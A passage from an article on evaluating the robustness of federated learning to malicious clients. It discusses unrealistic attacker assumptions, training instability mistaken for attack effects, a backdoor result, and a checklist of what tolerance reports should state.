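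Unstable training can look like the effect of an attack. When Malkani used the published learning rate for a breast-cancer dataset, 10 of 20 runs collapsed even though all the clients were honest. Anyone who tested only with attackers present would have blamed the attackers for such collapses.

Some tests give attackers unrealistic resources, such as the 60,000 malicious users in the Stack Overflow experiment. In most of their tests, Khan and colleagues also let attackers see every honest client's update, which someone controlling a few phones normally could not do. Tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that idealised devices and connections can strengthen backdoors too. Such tests are useful for finding a worst case, but they don't show how much damage to expect in an ordinary system.

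A missing guarantee can also be mistaken for proof of weakness. Nakada and colleagues give ordinary federated learning a certified accuracy of nearly zero with one malicious client, because their calculation assumes that this client controls the whole model. This figure alone does not show how much damage an attack would do. In their actual attacks, however, one to three malicious clients did plant a backdoor that worked almost every time.

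### What a report of tolerance must state

A reader can judge a claimed tolerance only if the report gives:

- the kind of corruption, and what an attacker can control and observe;
- the share of bad clients, the noise rate within them, the overall share of bad data and the largest client's weight;
- the dataset, the data split, the number of clients per round and the training schedule;
- accuracy at every tested level, including zero corruption, with the acceptable loss and the variation between runs;
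- how the researchers checked the test labels and which rounds they scored;
- results for each class and for the worst-served clients;
- results under the most harmful attack, including one designed against the method;
- results on the same corrupted data without the method, and on the clean data alone;
- any advance knowledge the method needs, such as the number of bad clients or a trusted dataset.
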